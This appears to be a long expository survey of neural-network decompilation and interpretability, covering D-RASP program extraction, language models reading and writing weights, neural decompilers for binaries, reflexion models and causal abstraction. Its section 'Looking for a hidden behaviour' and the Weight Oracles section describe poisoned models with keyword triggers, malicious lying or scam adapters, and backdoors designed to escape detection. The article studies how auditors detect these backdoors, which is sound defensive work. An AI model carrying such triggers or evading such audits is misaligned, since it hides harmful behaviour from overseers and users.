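The second half of the method works much like edge pruning. It trains the gates on all the connections to minimise

KL(original, pruned) + λ · (expected number of connections)

The first term measures how far the shortened program's predictions are from the network's. The constant λ sets how much accuracy to give up for a shorter program, and the researchers try many values. When a gate closes, a learned constant replaces what the connection carried, so the researchers don't have to choose between replacing it with zero and replacing it with an average. The training also finds the constants γ′.

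The researchers never write out all 16 million lines. They first remove connections between whole components, each of which corresponds to many lines. They then expand what is left into separate paths, remove more, and finally remove individual `select` terms.

Next, they try to replace the remaining matrices and functions with simple ones from a library. The library includes "the same token", "one position back" and "the start marker" for matrices, and "leave unchanged" and "keep only the largest entry" for MLP functions. They keep a replacement if the program still agrees well enough with the network. If nothing in the library fits a matrix, they retrain it so that most entries become zero or another whole number.

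The researchers measure agreement by match accuracy, the share of inputs on which the program's most likely token is the same as the network's at every scored position. They count a decompilation as successful if match accuracy is at least 90 per cent. This would be a very low standard for software, where a decompiled function that went wrong on one input in ten would be useless for most purposes. The standard is stricter for long answers, however, because a single wrong token makes the whole input a mismatch. If errors were independent, a program would need to agree with the network on about 99.9 per cent of tokens to match on 90 per cent of 100-token answers.

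In the published programs, the library replaced only 34 per cent of `select` operations, 30 per cent of `project` operations and 19 per cent of MLP functions. People who knew which task the network had learned had to interpret the rest from heat maps and sample inputs. The output is therefore somewhere between source code and a short list of labelled tables.

### A program that copies

The clearest result comes from a two-layer network that learned to copy a list in which no number occurs twice. Every operation in its program came from the library or was a simple constant. Without the notation for special cases, the program is:

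| Line | Code | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `s1 = select(q=pos, k=pos, op=(k==q-1))` | Each position selects the one before it |
| 2 | `a1 = aggregate(s=s1, v=token)` | `a1` is the previous token |
| 3 | `s2 = select(q=token, k=a1, op=(k==q))` | Each position selects earlier ones whose previous token is the same as its own token |
| 4 | `a2 = aggregate(s=s2, v=token)` | `a2` is the token found there |
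| 5 | `logits1 = project(inp=a2, op=(inp==out))` | That token gets a high score, unless it is a marker |
| 6 | `logits2 = project(op=i)` | The end marker gets a small constant advantage |
| 7 | `prediction = softmax(logits1+logits2)` | The scores become probabilities |

For the list 5, 8, 2, the input is a start marker, the three numbers and a separator. The network has to continue with 5, 8, 2 and an end marker.

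| Position | Token | `a1` | `a2` | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | start | start | | |
| 1 | 5 | start | | |
| 2 | 8 | 5 | | |
| 3 | 2 | 8 | | |
| 4 | separator | 2 | start and 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | separator | 8 | 8 |
| 6 | 8 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 7 | 2 | 8 | separator | end |

At the separator, a special case in line 3 selects the positions whose `a1` is the start marker. These are positions 0 and 1, because position 0 has nothing before it and can only select itself. Line 5 ignores the marker, so the prediction is 5. At position 5, the program looks for an earlier position that follows a 5, finds position 2 and predicts 8. At position 7, the only match is the separator, which line 5 also ignores, so the small advantage from line 6 is enough to end the list.

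Lines 1 to 4 are the induction head and its helper from earlier sections, but here a tool found them without anyone specifying what to look for. The program is also more general than a typical circuit, which might list a separate connection from each position where the matching number could be. Line 3 describes all these connections at once, for a list of any length the network can take. The program's output matches the network's on 94 per cent of inputs.

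One network has to determine which symbols can come next when brackets may be nested at most four deep. Its program averages all the tokens so far, which gives only each symbol's share of the text. Since there is always exactly one start marker, its share is that of a single token. After a start marker, three opening brackets and one closing bracket, the shares are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The difference between opening and closing brackets is 0.4, twice the start marker's share, so the text is two levels deep. The program allows another opening bracket only if this difference is less than four times the start marker's share.

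### How often it works

Huang and colleagues trained networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested whether they still performed well on inputs of up to 150. This kind of generalisation interested them because earlier work suggested that transformers generalise to longer inputs on tasks that have a short RASP program, but nobody had shown that the trained networks contain such programs.

| Tasks | Networks generalise | Decompiled | Networks don't generalise | Decompiled |
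|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| 17 formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The algorithmic tasks include sorting and counting. The three failures were adding binary numbers, copying a string with repeated symbols, and checking whether a string has an even number of ones. A formal language is a set of strings that follow a rule, such as strings of nested brackets.

The method reduced two networks that find the most frequent character in a string to the same three-line program. The full translation of the single-layer network was 56 lines long, and that of the four-layer network was 16,201,616 lines. The three-line program averages the tokens, scores each character in proportion to its share of the string, and turns the scores into probabilities.

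The method also removes some accidental differences between networks. The researchers trained ten networks on this task that differed only in their random starting numbers. Pruning left seven different computation graphs, but all ten networks gave the same program, because the program is the same whichever head performs a step. In other cases the programs differ. One network had learned to copy strings by comparing two earlier tokens separately. After further training it combined three tokens in an MLP layer instead, although it copied no better than before.

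The success counts are slightly too high. Replacing operations with library versions lowered the match from 92 to 80 per cent for one published program and from 94 to 86 per cent for another. Other networks trained on the same two tasks gave programs that stayed above 90 per cent.

### Does failure mean that there is no program?

Huang and colleagues attribute the failures to the networks rather than to their method. They argue that a network that can't handle longer inputs probably relies on a tangle of heuristics, so there is no short program to find. But some of these networks may contain a short program that the method missed.

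Two results support their reading. The failed networks mostly stayed dense even when the researchers dropped the linear assumption and pruned them with the original layer norm, so the assumption alone doesn't explain the failures. According to theory, a closely related RASP dialect cannot express one of the languages that failed, in which the last symbol other than 2 must be a 0.

But the five languages on which networks generalised and decompilation still failed are evidence against it. The method found programs for brackets nested at most two, four and twelve deep, but failed for a depth of three, although changing the 4 to a 3 in the program above would solve the task. Another of the five languages consists of strings that never contain three zeros in a row. The network got every test right at every length, but the method found no program. A short D-RASP program for this language exists,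 since it only has to look one position back and forbid a zero if the last two tokens were both zeros.

This shows that the method's failure is weak evidence about the task. It doesn't prove that the method missed a program, because a network can solve a task in a complicated way even if a simple one exists. In all five cases, layer norm seems to have contributed substantially to the network's computation. A network could use layer norm's rescaling in a simple, regular way that D-RASP can't express, and this method would then make the network appear complicated.

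Another reason for doubt is that the researchers required each program to match the network on inputs of up to 150 tokens, and a network that doesn't generalise to long inputs may behave erratically on them. They therefore took six networks that were almost perfect up to 50 tokens and poor beyond 100, and tried to match them only up to 50. Linearising and pruning then worked for three of the six, so those three did have a simple method for short inputs and had originally failed because of their behaviour on long ones. The other three still failed, which is better evidence for the researchers' view.

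The connection between generalisation and decompilation also weakens when more networks are examined. Ten networks were trained to copy strings in which no pair of neighbouring symbols recurs. All of them generalised, but only seven could be decompiled. On a task that interleaves three strings of zeros and ones, none of the ten networks generalised, but the method still decompiled two.

The successes are much more informative than the failures. A short program that matches a network on new inputs is good evidence that the network computes something similar. A failure might mean that no short program exists, that the program needs an operation that D-RASP lacks, or that the search got stuck.

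### What about language models?

Huang and colleagues have not applied the method to language models. They think an entire language model is unlikely to be equivalent to a short RASP program, because it has to learn grammar, facts and many different tasks. They consider it plausible that language models contain short subprograms for particular tasks, but leave testing this to future work. Induction heads are some evidence for such subprograms, since they occur in language models and do essentially what the copying program does.

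The assumption that layer norm is linear may be less of a problem than it seems. The researchers cite evidence that fine-tuning can make language models satisfy it with little loss of performance. The method also assumes that a network learns a separate vector for each position, as GPT-2 does, but most newer language models encode positions differently.

Size is a greater obstacle. GPT-2's smallest version has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so every layer would multiply the number of variables by 26, and the full translation would have about 6 × 10^32 lines. Pruning in stages avoids writing out every line, but it helps only if very few lines matter. The copying network has a vocabulary of about 150 numbers, so a person can look at a heat map of its token matrix. With GPT-2's 50,000 or so tokens, each such matrix would have about 2.5 billion entries, and few of the matrices would show a neat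 diagonal. Much of a language model's knowledge, such as which capital belongs to which state, may have no shorter form than a long table.

Extracting one subprogram at a time would be more realistic than decompiling a whole language model, and reverse engineers rarely decompile everything either. The copying program is general because it matches its network on everything the network was trained to do. But to extract a subprogram from a language model, researchers would have to choose prompts that require it, and the result might match the model only on those prompts, as a circuit does.

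## Can a language model read weights as if they were code?

The decompiler for small transformers can describe a network only with D-RASP's few operations, whereas a language model can write any kind of program and explain it in English. Reverse engineers already use language models to decompile binaries, and in November 2026 several groups tested whether the newest models can do the same with weights. The models succeeded with networks that another language model had written, but with networks trained in the ordinary way, they mostly recovered which inputs matter and much less of what the network does with them.

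### Readable code that does something else

Rule-based decompilers such as Ghidra produce awkward code that is usually right. Neural decompilers are language models that learn from pairs of binaries and source code, and they write code that looks like a programmer's. Sometimes it does something different from the original. *Decaf* gives the example of a C function that splits a number into a width and a height. The original tries widths of 1, 2, 3 and so on until the width is at least as large as the height and the two multiply to exactly the right number. The neural decompiler LLM4Decompile turned this into a neat loop but left out the check on the product:

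| Number | Original function | Neural decompilation |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4 and 3 | 4 and 3 |
| 10 | 5 and 2 | 3 and 3 |

Someone who tried only 12 would think the code was right. Ghidra's version is correct but contains a `goto` and names like `iVar1`. People who read from the top down are especially likely to miss the error, because the neural version looks like the code they expect.

Kohli, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, tested eight decompilation methods that use language models. They used 45,000 samples, made by compiling 500 C functions for nine types of processor with various settings. Code from the best method, Agent4Decompile, behaved correctly for 58 per cent of the samples. For the others, the figure was between 3 and 35 per cent. Many failures are easy to spot because the code doesn't compile or doesn't fit the functions that call it. But for 5 to 20 per cent of the samples,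 depending on the method, the code passed both of these tests and still behaved wrongly. Several methods ran on an open model with 31 billion parameters, so stronger models might do better.

One response is to generate many versions of the code and choose between them automatically. *Decaf* discards versions that don't compile, then uses a second model to compare the machine code of the rest with the original binary. It produced correct code for 83.9 per cent of functions in one test set, compared with 26.0 per cent for the strongest earlier model. The test covered only one type of processor, so the figure isn't comparable with those of Kohli and colleagues.

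Another response is to prove that the code is right. *Faultless* (Dramko, Le Goues and Schwartz, 2026) compares two versions of a function, one from a neural decompiler and one from a rule-based decompiler. The tool runs both with symbols in place of inputs, then tries to prove that they return the same values, leave the same data in memory and make the same calls to other functions. The answer is either "equivalent" or "unable to show equivalent", because no algorithm can settle every case. On a collection of realistic functions, 90.1 per cent of the checks took less than a second. The method needs a second version that is ugly but mostly trustworthy, and nobody has a rule-based decompiler that could supply one for trained networks.

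### What GPT-6 Astra did with weights

On 2 November, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) reported in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* that GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI, can read, repair and write the weights of other networks. They call this weight-space programming. The next day, Honnibal (2026) objected in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post* that the experiments used very different techniques. In some, Astra had only a list of numbers in its prompt, while in others it could analyse the weights with Python or run the network. The table below is a shortened version of his.

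| Task | Weights | Python? | Ran the network? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the game a network plays | 17,000 | No | No | 4 of 4 |
| Name the shape a network draws | 24,000 | No | No | 3 of 3 |
| Repair a controller for a simulated car | 172,000 | No | No, but saw a record of one failure | Success rate rose from 0 to 100% |
| Write networks for three games | 20,000 | No | No | Beat the longest-trained networks at one game |
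| Identify the language of a small text model and its copying heads | 7.2 million | Yes | No | 3 of 3 |
| Write a network that plays Go | 1.5 million | Yes | Up to 50 times | Beat trained networks |
| Tell which of two models flatters its users | 270 million | Yes | No | Failed |
| The same, with attention patterns | 270 million | Yes | Yes | 3 of 3 |
| Improve Qwen3.5-0.8B at mathematics | 800 million | Yes | 50 times | Score rose from 7.9 to 48.1% |

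Only the first three tasks involve reading raw weights without tools. The mathematics result, which attracted the most attention, is closer to ordinary debugging. Maier (2026) reports in *Weight-Space Programming* that Astra noticed the model often got stuck repeating itself, traced this to one direction that two MLP layers write into the residual stream, and removed that direction by editing 0.016 per cent of the weights. The share of answers that hit the length limit fell from 93 to 33 per cent. The edit let the model finish more of its answers but didn't make it better at mathematics. Goedecke (2026) points out in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* that a competent human researcher would have used the same procedure.

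The result on copying heads is better evidence that Astra can analyse trained weights. Astra had to find the attention heads that copy earlier text, using Python but without running the models. In all three models, its lists matched the heads that Takehi and colleagues had identified by measurement, with no false positives. Astra did this by static analysis, using a method that Elhage and colleagues had published, which multiplies weight matrices together to see what a head does.

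### Turning a written network back into Python

Goworek, Hickey and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute began a three-day replication the day after the original post. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), they first confirmed that Astra can write a working network in a single reply, without tools. Its networks for Breakout, in which a paddle at the bottom of the screen keeps a ball in play, scored 514, 550 and 307, compared with 517 for the original network. To find out whether Astra was recalling a network from its training data, they also asked it for networks to play mirror-image and upside-down versions of the game. These scored 515 on average, while the network for the standard game scored almost nothing on either version.

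The network from the original post is easy to describe. It uses only six of the 32 units in its first layer. Two track which way the ball is moving, and four predict the column where it will land after bouncing off the walls. The second layer moves the paddle towards that column. No part of the network looks at the bricks. Its weights are also very unlike those of a network that learned the game by reinforcement learning, in which training rewards a network for scoring points:

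| | Astra's network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Weights other than zero | 815 of 20,486 | Nearly all |
| Typical size of these weights | 10 | 0.08 |
| Largest weight | 1,000 | Below 9 |

A unit with very large weights corresponds directly to an `if` statement, because even a small change in its input turns it fully on or off.

Goworek and colleagues then asked Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, working separately, to translate this network into Python. The models received the weights, the architecture, and the game's rules and source code. They could analyse the weights with Python but were told not to run the network or simulate the game. Opus took about six minutes and Astra about four. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested, and they averaged exactly the same score over 1,000 games.

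Even with no information about the game, the models produced programs that matched the network on every possible board, and Opus still identified which inputs were the ball and the paddle. They decompiled three weaker networks made by other language models just as accurately, reproducing the networks' mistakes. One of these networks scored only 1 point, so the models must have described what it does rather than what a good player would do.

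By the standard of the earlier sections, this is a working analogue of decompilation, and the evidence for it is stronger than for most methods used on networks. But unlike ordinary networks, these implement a strategy that Astra chose before it wrote the weights, and the two decompiled programs matched Astra's description of that strategy. The models were reversing a compilation, much like the earlier system that recovered RASP programs from Tracr's output.

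Two other results support this reading. Language models could write a good strategy as Python before they could write it as weights. Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, wrote a program that scored 580 at Breakout, but the network it wrote scored about 31. Astra's networks were also much worse at recognising handwritten digits, a task for which nobody knows a short program. They got 49.6 per cent right on average, compared with 82.0 per cent for comparing each image with the average image of each digit and 96.7 per cent for a trained network of the same size.

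### What the models find in trained weights

Naming the game that a trained network plays sounds harder than it is. The network's input is a 10 × 10 grid with five channels, and the prompt labels the channels: the agent, moving objects, reward targets, obstacles and the previous frame. Each of the 500 inputs has a connection to each of 32 units, so 16,000 of the 17,253 weights connect a known square and a known kind of object to the first layer. Goedecke needed only three lines of Python to turn these weights into a picture. For each square and channel, he calculated

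strength = √(Σ_u w_u²)

where w_u is the weight to unit *u*, and plotted the results as a heatmap. In Breakout, the agent's channel shows a line along the bottom of the grid, where the paddle moves. The Pac-Man heatmap shows the maze.

Goworek and colleagues explain that this works because the weights from a square keep their small starting values if no object ever appears there during training. The heatmap therefore mostly records where objects appeared. Shuffling the weights destroys this record, and the accuracy of Astra and Opus fell from 12 out of 12 each to chance.

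To test whether Astra could read anything else, they trained networks on three new games and asked about each one three times:

- In Whac-A-Mole, the player walks to a mole and hits it by choosing "do nothing". Astra found the nine holes and named the game every time, but thought that the player caught moles by stepping on them.
- In a reversed Space Invaders, the player is an asteroid that falls towards a ship and dodges its bullets. Astra described the descent, the moving hazards and the target on the bottom row. It never noticed that the ship fired the hazards, and it called the game Frogger each time.
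- In a shooting game, the player stays on the middle row, and "up" and "down" fire shots. In one run, Astra reasoned that these actions must do something other than move the player, because their weights were strong although the player never left the row. It correctly suggested shooting. The other two runs missed this.

The shooting game shows that Astra can sometimes infer what an action does, but not reliably. A single success can also make a model look more capable than it is. Willison (2026) reports in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too* that a much smaller open model correctly named the Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout networks. When Goworek and colleagues ran the same model 33 times on each of four games, it was right in 50 of 132 runs, which is better than guessing but far from dependable.

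Ahmed's experiments with image classifiers had no labels like "agent" to help. The renumbering test described earlier showed that Claude Opus 5.5 took its class names from the standard order of CIFAR-10. Its arithmetic was often impressive. When it was shown a network after only three updates, it inferred that there had been about three. It worked this out from some of the network's running averages, which start at 1 and keep nine tenths of their old value at each update, because their values were close to 0.9³ = 0.729.

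Claude's interpretations were much worse. It identified networks trained on Japanese characters as classifiers of handwritten digits, and networks trained on photographs of fast food as CIFAR-10 classifiers. It described a network that sorted satellite images with 99.57 per cent accuracy as an animal classifier, and labelled the output for trees "frog". When Ahmed shuffled the weights of a CIFAR-10 network, Claude noticed that the usual division into vehicles and animals was missing and lowered its confidence from 90 to 45 per cent. But it still guessed CIFAR-10 and didn't notice the shuffling.

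Ahmed proposes that the model calculates simple properties of the first and last layers and fills in the meaning from familiar datasets. This explanation fits the errors well, but he ran most of the tests only once. The model also had to work through about 125,000 weights without a calculator, which may be impossible for any reader.

### Looking for a hidden behaviour

Reading weights would be most valuable for finding behaviour that test prompts don't trigger. Goworek and colleagues tried this with language models of 190 million parameters. They poisoned some with training examples that taught them to produce gibberish after a certain keyword. Astra received the weights of a clean model and a poisoned one as text files and had to identify the poisoned one without running any code.

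Astra succeeded in all ten runs when the poisoned examples had been part of the main training. When they came in a short period of extra training at the end, it succeeded in seven of ten, and guessing would do at least that well about one time in six. It never found the keyword. Its evidence in the ten successful runs was that the vectors for some very rare tokens had changed in one model but not in the other. Astra thought these tokens were the trigger, but they had more likely changed because of the gibberish, which the researchers had drawn from the whole vocabulary. As with the heatmaps, Astra could tell from the weights what had occurred in training but guessed the rest.

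The researchers also trained adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that change how a model behaves. When the malicious adapter made the model lie or run a scam all the time, Astra identified it in 23 of 32 pairs. Astra did no better than chance when the bad behaviour depended on a keyword. An auditor would most need help with the keyword case, since ordinary testing can reveal a model that lies constantly.

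### Is it the weights or the calculator?

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, separated two things that the earlier experiments had mixed: seeing the weights and being able to calculate. They trained small networks on simulated hospital data to predict whether patients with a brain haemorrhage would die. Some of the data contained a planted relationship, such as a risk that rises once a laboratory value passes 6. Astra had to describe the relationship under one of three conditions:

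| What Astra had | Size of the networks | Planted relationship found |
|---|---|---|
| The weights, but no tools | 353 weights | 12 of 12 runs |
| The weights, but no tools | 3,457 weights | 8 of 12 runs |
| A calculator and the weights | 353 to 38,401 weights | 21 of 21 runs |
| A calculator and only the network's predictions | 3,457 and 38,401 weights | 12 of 12 runs |

With a calculator, Astra also succeeded in all six runs on networks with three hidden layers, for a total of 39 out of 39. Without one, it wrote that it could not do the calculations it had planned for the larger networks. Instead, it worked out how the network behaves near one average patient, which often misses how the network behaves elsewhere.

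Astra really did read the smallest networks. Their units use the function tanh, for which

v · tanh(w · x) = (−v) · tanh(−w · x)

so reversing the signs of all the weights around a unit leaves its effect the same. Liu and Yang reversed half of the units in two networks and put all the units in a different order. Nearly every number in the prompt changed, but Astra found the same relationships at the same strengths.

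Access to the weights made no difference once Astra had a calculator. This seriously challenges the idea that reading weights is what matters, but it may not apply to language models. The hospital networks have at most 20 inputs, which an agent with a calculator can explore thoroughly. Nobody can try every possible keyword on a language model, so an auditor who has only its outputs may never see the hidden behaviour.

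### A model trained to read weights

In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained a language model to read the weights of transformers with one layer and about 2,000 parameters. The model receives each row of a weight matrix as a vector in place of a word. They first asked it to calculate a transformer's output and found, as in the hospital experiments, that the difficulty lay in the calculation. When the model had to calculate a whole MLP block at once, it was right only 45 per cent of the time, no better than if it had ignored the MLP weights. Its accuracy rose to 99 per cent when it did one matrix multiplication at a time and ordinary code did the rest.

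They then trained a model of the same kind to answer questions about unusual weights, such as whether a network has neurons that never become active. None of the networks used in training had a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular token triggers, but the model's answers still helped to identify networks that did. The model rated a backdoored network as more suspicious than a clean one in 93 per cent of pairs for a standard type of backdoor and 81 per cent for a mixture that included types designed to escape detection, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

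A simple statistic did slightly better than the trained model on standard backdoors in the mixed test. On the faintest backdoors, it did worse than guessing, while the trained model was right for 77 per cent of pairs. However, at a setting that caught 94 per cent of standard backdoors, the model also flagged a fifth of the clean networks. Kabra and colleagues acknowledge that the model detects statistical traces of a backdoor rather than the mechanism. An auditor can use it to choose which network to examine, but not to predict what that network will do.

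### Could trained weights become as readable?

When a language model compiles a strategy into weights, it decides what each unit should do before it chooses the numbers, so there is a short program for a reader to recover. A trained network may not have one, though the D-RASP work found short programs in some trained transformers, and Astra could read very small trained networks. The comparison is somewhat unfair to trained networks, because the models could use Python when they decompiled Astra's Breakout network but not when they read the trained game networks.

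The pace of progress is one good reason to expect the gap to close. In tests by Goworek and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, answered "Freeway" for 19 of 20 game networks. Opus 5, from July 2026, got 28 of 29 right, and by September Astra could write strong networks as well. Lex Toumbourou reported that Claude Fable 5.2 did much better than Opus 5.5 in his tests (quoted in Downes 2026, *Weight-Space Programming builds neural networks like a 1990s researcher*).

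Tools should help too, because many of the failures involved calculations that a computer does easily. An agent with full access could propose a program, run it alongside the network, find an input on which their outputs differ and revise the program. Neural decompilers for binaries improved a great deal once they had feedback from compiling and running the code they produced. Researchers can also train as many small networks with planted behaviours as they like, which gives a model that reads weights examples with known answers.

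Some future networks may contain more compiled weights from the start. Kim's *A Language Model Architecture Whose Initial Weights an LLM Can Write* describes a language model in which a program, written by another language model, fills 97 per cent of the stored weights with statistics from a large body of text. The origin of these weights is known exactly, but the model still needs a trained network of 103 million parameters to use them.

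Running the network lets the agent correct its program only on the inputs it tries, so the program could still leave out a poisoned model's keyword. A Python program that copies out the network's matrices and multiplies them would match the network perfectly but be no easier to understand than the weights. The agent therefore needs a program that is short as well as accurate, and there may not be one for a whole language model.

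## How can an explanation be checked against the network?

A language model that reads a network's weights can propose an explanation of the network within minutes, but someone still has to check whether it is right. Maintainers of old software have a similar problem, because they often have a diagram of a system, or their own idea of how it works, that may not match the code. Software engineers have tools that compare such a design with the code. Interpretability researchers have a test that is stricter in one respect, because they change values inside the network and check the consequences. However, many different explanations can pass this test, and almost any explanation can pass if researchers don't limit how they match it to the network.

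### Comparing a sketch with the code

Engineers often picture a system as a few boxes with arrows between them. Murphy, Notkin and Sullivan (1995), in *Software Reflexion Models*, warn that these sketches are almost always inaccurate, and present a tool that shows where. It needs three inputs:

1. The sketch, which shows the parts that the engineer believes the system has and which of them call one another.
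2. A list of the actual calls between functions, which another tool extracts from the source code.
3. A map that assigns files or functions to the boxes. One line of the map can cover many files.

The tool uses the map to turn the actual calls into arrows between boxes. If D is the set of arrows the engineer drew and C is the set that comes from the code, the result has three parts:

- agreements = C ∩ D
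- divergences = C − D, the calls that the engineer did not expect
- absences = D − C, the expected calls that do not exist

In a one-hour session, a developer who knew other Unix systems tried this on the memory management of NetBSD, a system with about 250,000 lines of C. The list contained more than 15,000 calls, but his map had only seven lines. He expected the pager, which moves data between memory and disk, to call the file system. The tool found no such calls, but found calls from the file system to the pager. After studying the divergences, he concluded that the file system contained optimisations that relied on information from the pager.

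The main industrial case is Microsoft Excel, which then had about 1.2 million lines of C. An engineer with more than ten years at Microsoft wanted to separate a component from the rest. He compared a sketch of 15 boxes with 119,637 calls and references to shared data. *Reengineering with reflexion models* (Murphy and Notkin, 1997) reports that he had a first result within a day and refined it for four weeks. He estimated that getting to know the code equally well by other means might have taken him up to two years. This was one person's guess, and nobody did the same job without the tool for comparison.

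His map eventually grew to more than 1,600 entries. *Extending and Managing Software Reflexion Models* (Murphy, Notkin and Sullivan, 1997) reports that he left many inconsistencies unexplained, almost all of them in parts of Excel that did not matter for his task. He considered this an advantage. A University of Washington course slide quotes him saying it was "very easy to ignore stuff that is not interesting".

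The tool compares only structure, so a function that calls the right functions but calculates the wrong thing looks correct. It also depends on the engineer's first sketch. Le Gear's *Software Reflexion Modelling* cites two studies in which people needed to know the field well to use the method successfully.

The method would not work on a dense network if copied directly. When Murphy and her colleagues applied the tool to a teaching compiler that students found hard to change, it showed divergences between almost every pair of boxes. A dense network would always produce this result, because nearly every part can affect every later part.

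### Recording what the code does

Maintainers also need to know whether a change has altered a program's behaviour. Ordinary tests check that code does what it should, but for legacy code that may be unknown. In *Characterization Testing*, Feathers recommends recording what the code actually does. The programmer writes a test with a deliberately wrong expected answer, runs it, reads the real answer in the error message and puts that into the test.

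Feathers gives the example of a function that seems to remove HTML tags from text. Tracing its code for the text `3 < 5` shows that it returns only the 3 and a space, because it treats `<` as the start of a tag and deletes everything after it. This output is probably a mistake, but a characterisation test would still record it because somebody may depend on it. Feathers once fixed a bug and received complaints from users who had thought it was a feature.

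It is easy to write a test that passes no matter what the code does. The ploeh blog's *empirical characterization testing* (2025) therefore recommends breaking the code on purpose, checking that the test fails, and then undoing the change.

Characterisation tests work on networks with hardly any adaptation. Researchers can save a model's answers to a set of prompts, edit or retrain the model, and run the same prompts again. Match accuracy, the measure used for decompiled transformers, is a similar test that compares the original model's answers with those of a program instead of an edited model. As in software, these tests cover only the recorded inputs and do not explain the behaviour.

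### Swapping values between two runs

Causal abstraction is a method for testing claims about what the parts of a network compute. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes three stages. Researchers first write their explanation as a small causal model, a set of variables and rules for calculating them. They then match each variable to a part of the network. Finally, they make the same change to a variable and its matching part and compare the results.

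Their example is a network that adds three digits, x, y and z. The hypothesis is that it first calculates S = x + y, holds the result at a place L, and then adds z. Ordinary answers can't test this, because a network that adds y and z first gives the same totals. An interchange intervention can:

1. Choose a base input, (1, 2, 3), and a source input, (4, 5, 6). The normal answer for the base is 6.
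2. In the causal model, calculate S for the source, which is 4 + 5 = 9, and use it in the calculation for the base. The answer changes to 9 + 3 = 12.
3. Run the network on the source and save the activations at L.
4. Run the network on the base, but replace the activations at L with the saved ones. If the hypothesis is right, the network also answers 12.

This is activation patching with an exact prediction. Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of pairs for which the network and the causal model give the same answer:

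IIA = (1/n) · Σ 1[N(b, L from s) = C(b, S from s)]

Here N is the network, C is the causal model, b is the base, s is the source and n is the number of pairs. The bracket is 1 if the two answers are equal and 0 otherwise. The next table compares what would happen if the hypothesis were right with what would happen if L held only x.

| Base | Source | Causal model | Network, if L holds x + y | Network, if L holds only x |
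|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 3) | (4, 5, 6) | 12 | 12 | 9 |
| (5, 0, 1) | (2, 3, 8) | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| (4, 4, 2) | (0, 9, 5) | 11 | 11 | 6 |
| (1, 2, 3) | (7, 2, 0) | 12 | 12 | 12 |

The IIA is 1 in the first case and 0.25 in the second. The wrong hypothesis passes on the last pair because both inputs have the same y, and a test set full of such pairs would make it look right. Three digits give only a million pairs, so researchers could try them all, but for language they have to choose a sample.

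Geiger and colleagues applied the method to networks that judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The sentences combined words like "every", "no" and "not" in complicated ways. BERT, an early transformer, got 88 per cent right, and an older type of network got 46 per cent. The swaps indicated that BERT partly followed the logical steps behind the correct answers, while the other network did not.

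Because of superposition, a variable may not have neurons of its own. Distributed alignment search, which *Finding Alignments* describes, looks for directions instead. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) is its full title. If the columns of a matrix R are perpendicular directions of length 1, the swap changes the base activation h_b to

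h_b + R · Rᵀ · (h_s − h_b)

so that only the part along those directions comes from the source activation h_s. Training adjusts R until the swaps produce the answers that the causal model predicts, while the network's own weights stay fixed. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) applied this approach to the language model Alpaca. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) concludes that a Llama model reasons about cyclic concepts, which start again after the last item as the months do, by ordinary base-10 addition. The small network that added on a clock-like scale had used sines and cosines for a similar job.

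In causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, researchers instead make the swaps that should *not* change the answer if the hypothesis is right. For the base (1, 2, 3), the activations at L can come from (2, 1, 7), because x + y is 3 there too. Those that carry z can come from (8, 0, 3), and any that are irrelevant under the hypothesis can come from random inputs. If the network often stops answering 6, the hypothesis is incomplete or wrong. Unlike a swap at L alone, this tests claims that a part does not matter. But vague hypotheses pass easily. If the hypothesis is only that the answer depends on all three digits, it permits hardly any swaps, so the answer has little chance to change.

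### What a single score leaves out

In a reflexion model, a box labelled "x + y" in the engineer's sketch would count as correct if it had the right arrows. The swap test, or interchange intervention, also checks the label's meaning by showing whether the rest of the network uses the value as x + y.

The reflexion tool checks every extracted call, so it can list each unexpected arrow and each expected arrow that has no corresponding calls. But IIA doesn't provide such a list. An IIA of 0.8 shows that something is wrong, but not which connection the explanation lacks or wrongly includes. A sample of swaps also can't establish that a connection is absent, since it might matter for pairs outside the sample.

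An explanation can get a perfect score even if the network has connections that the explanation does not mention. Geiger and colleagues point out that the activations at L may also depend on z. A reflexion model would show this dependence as a divergence, but the hypothesis still passes if the information about z at L does not affect the answer. Without this tolerance, no simple explanation of a dense network could pass.

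*Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) comes closest to producing a list of divergences. Its method sorts inputs into groups within which swaps mostly work as predicted, then trains a classifier to recognise which group a new input belongs to. If an explanation of addition fails mainly when x + y is 10 or more, a researcher might add a variable for the carried digit. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) combines several simple causal models, since a network may not process all inputs the same way. Both approaches show which inputs an explanation fails on, but the researcher still has to work out which part of the network is responsible.

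### Thousands of explanations for one network

A high score would mean more if only one explanation could achieve it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, examined networks small enough for them to try a very large number of explanations. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and had learned XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are many ways to calculate this from simpler operations, for example:

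(a or b) and not (a and b)

(a and not b) or (b and not a)

The researchers tested two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways to match the algorithms' variables to the network with perfect IIA, including at least one for each algorithm. They also found 85 circuits that computed XOR without the rest of the network. Each circuit's neurons could be consistently read as logical operations in an average of 536 ways, giving more than 45,000 explanations in total.

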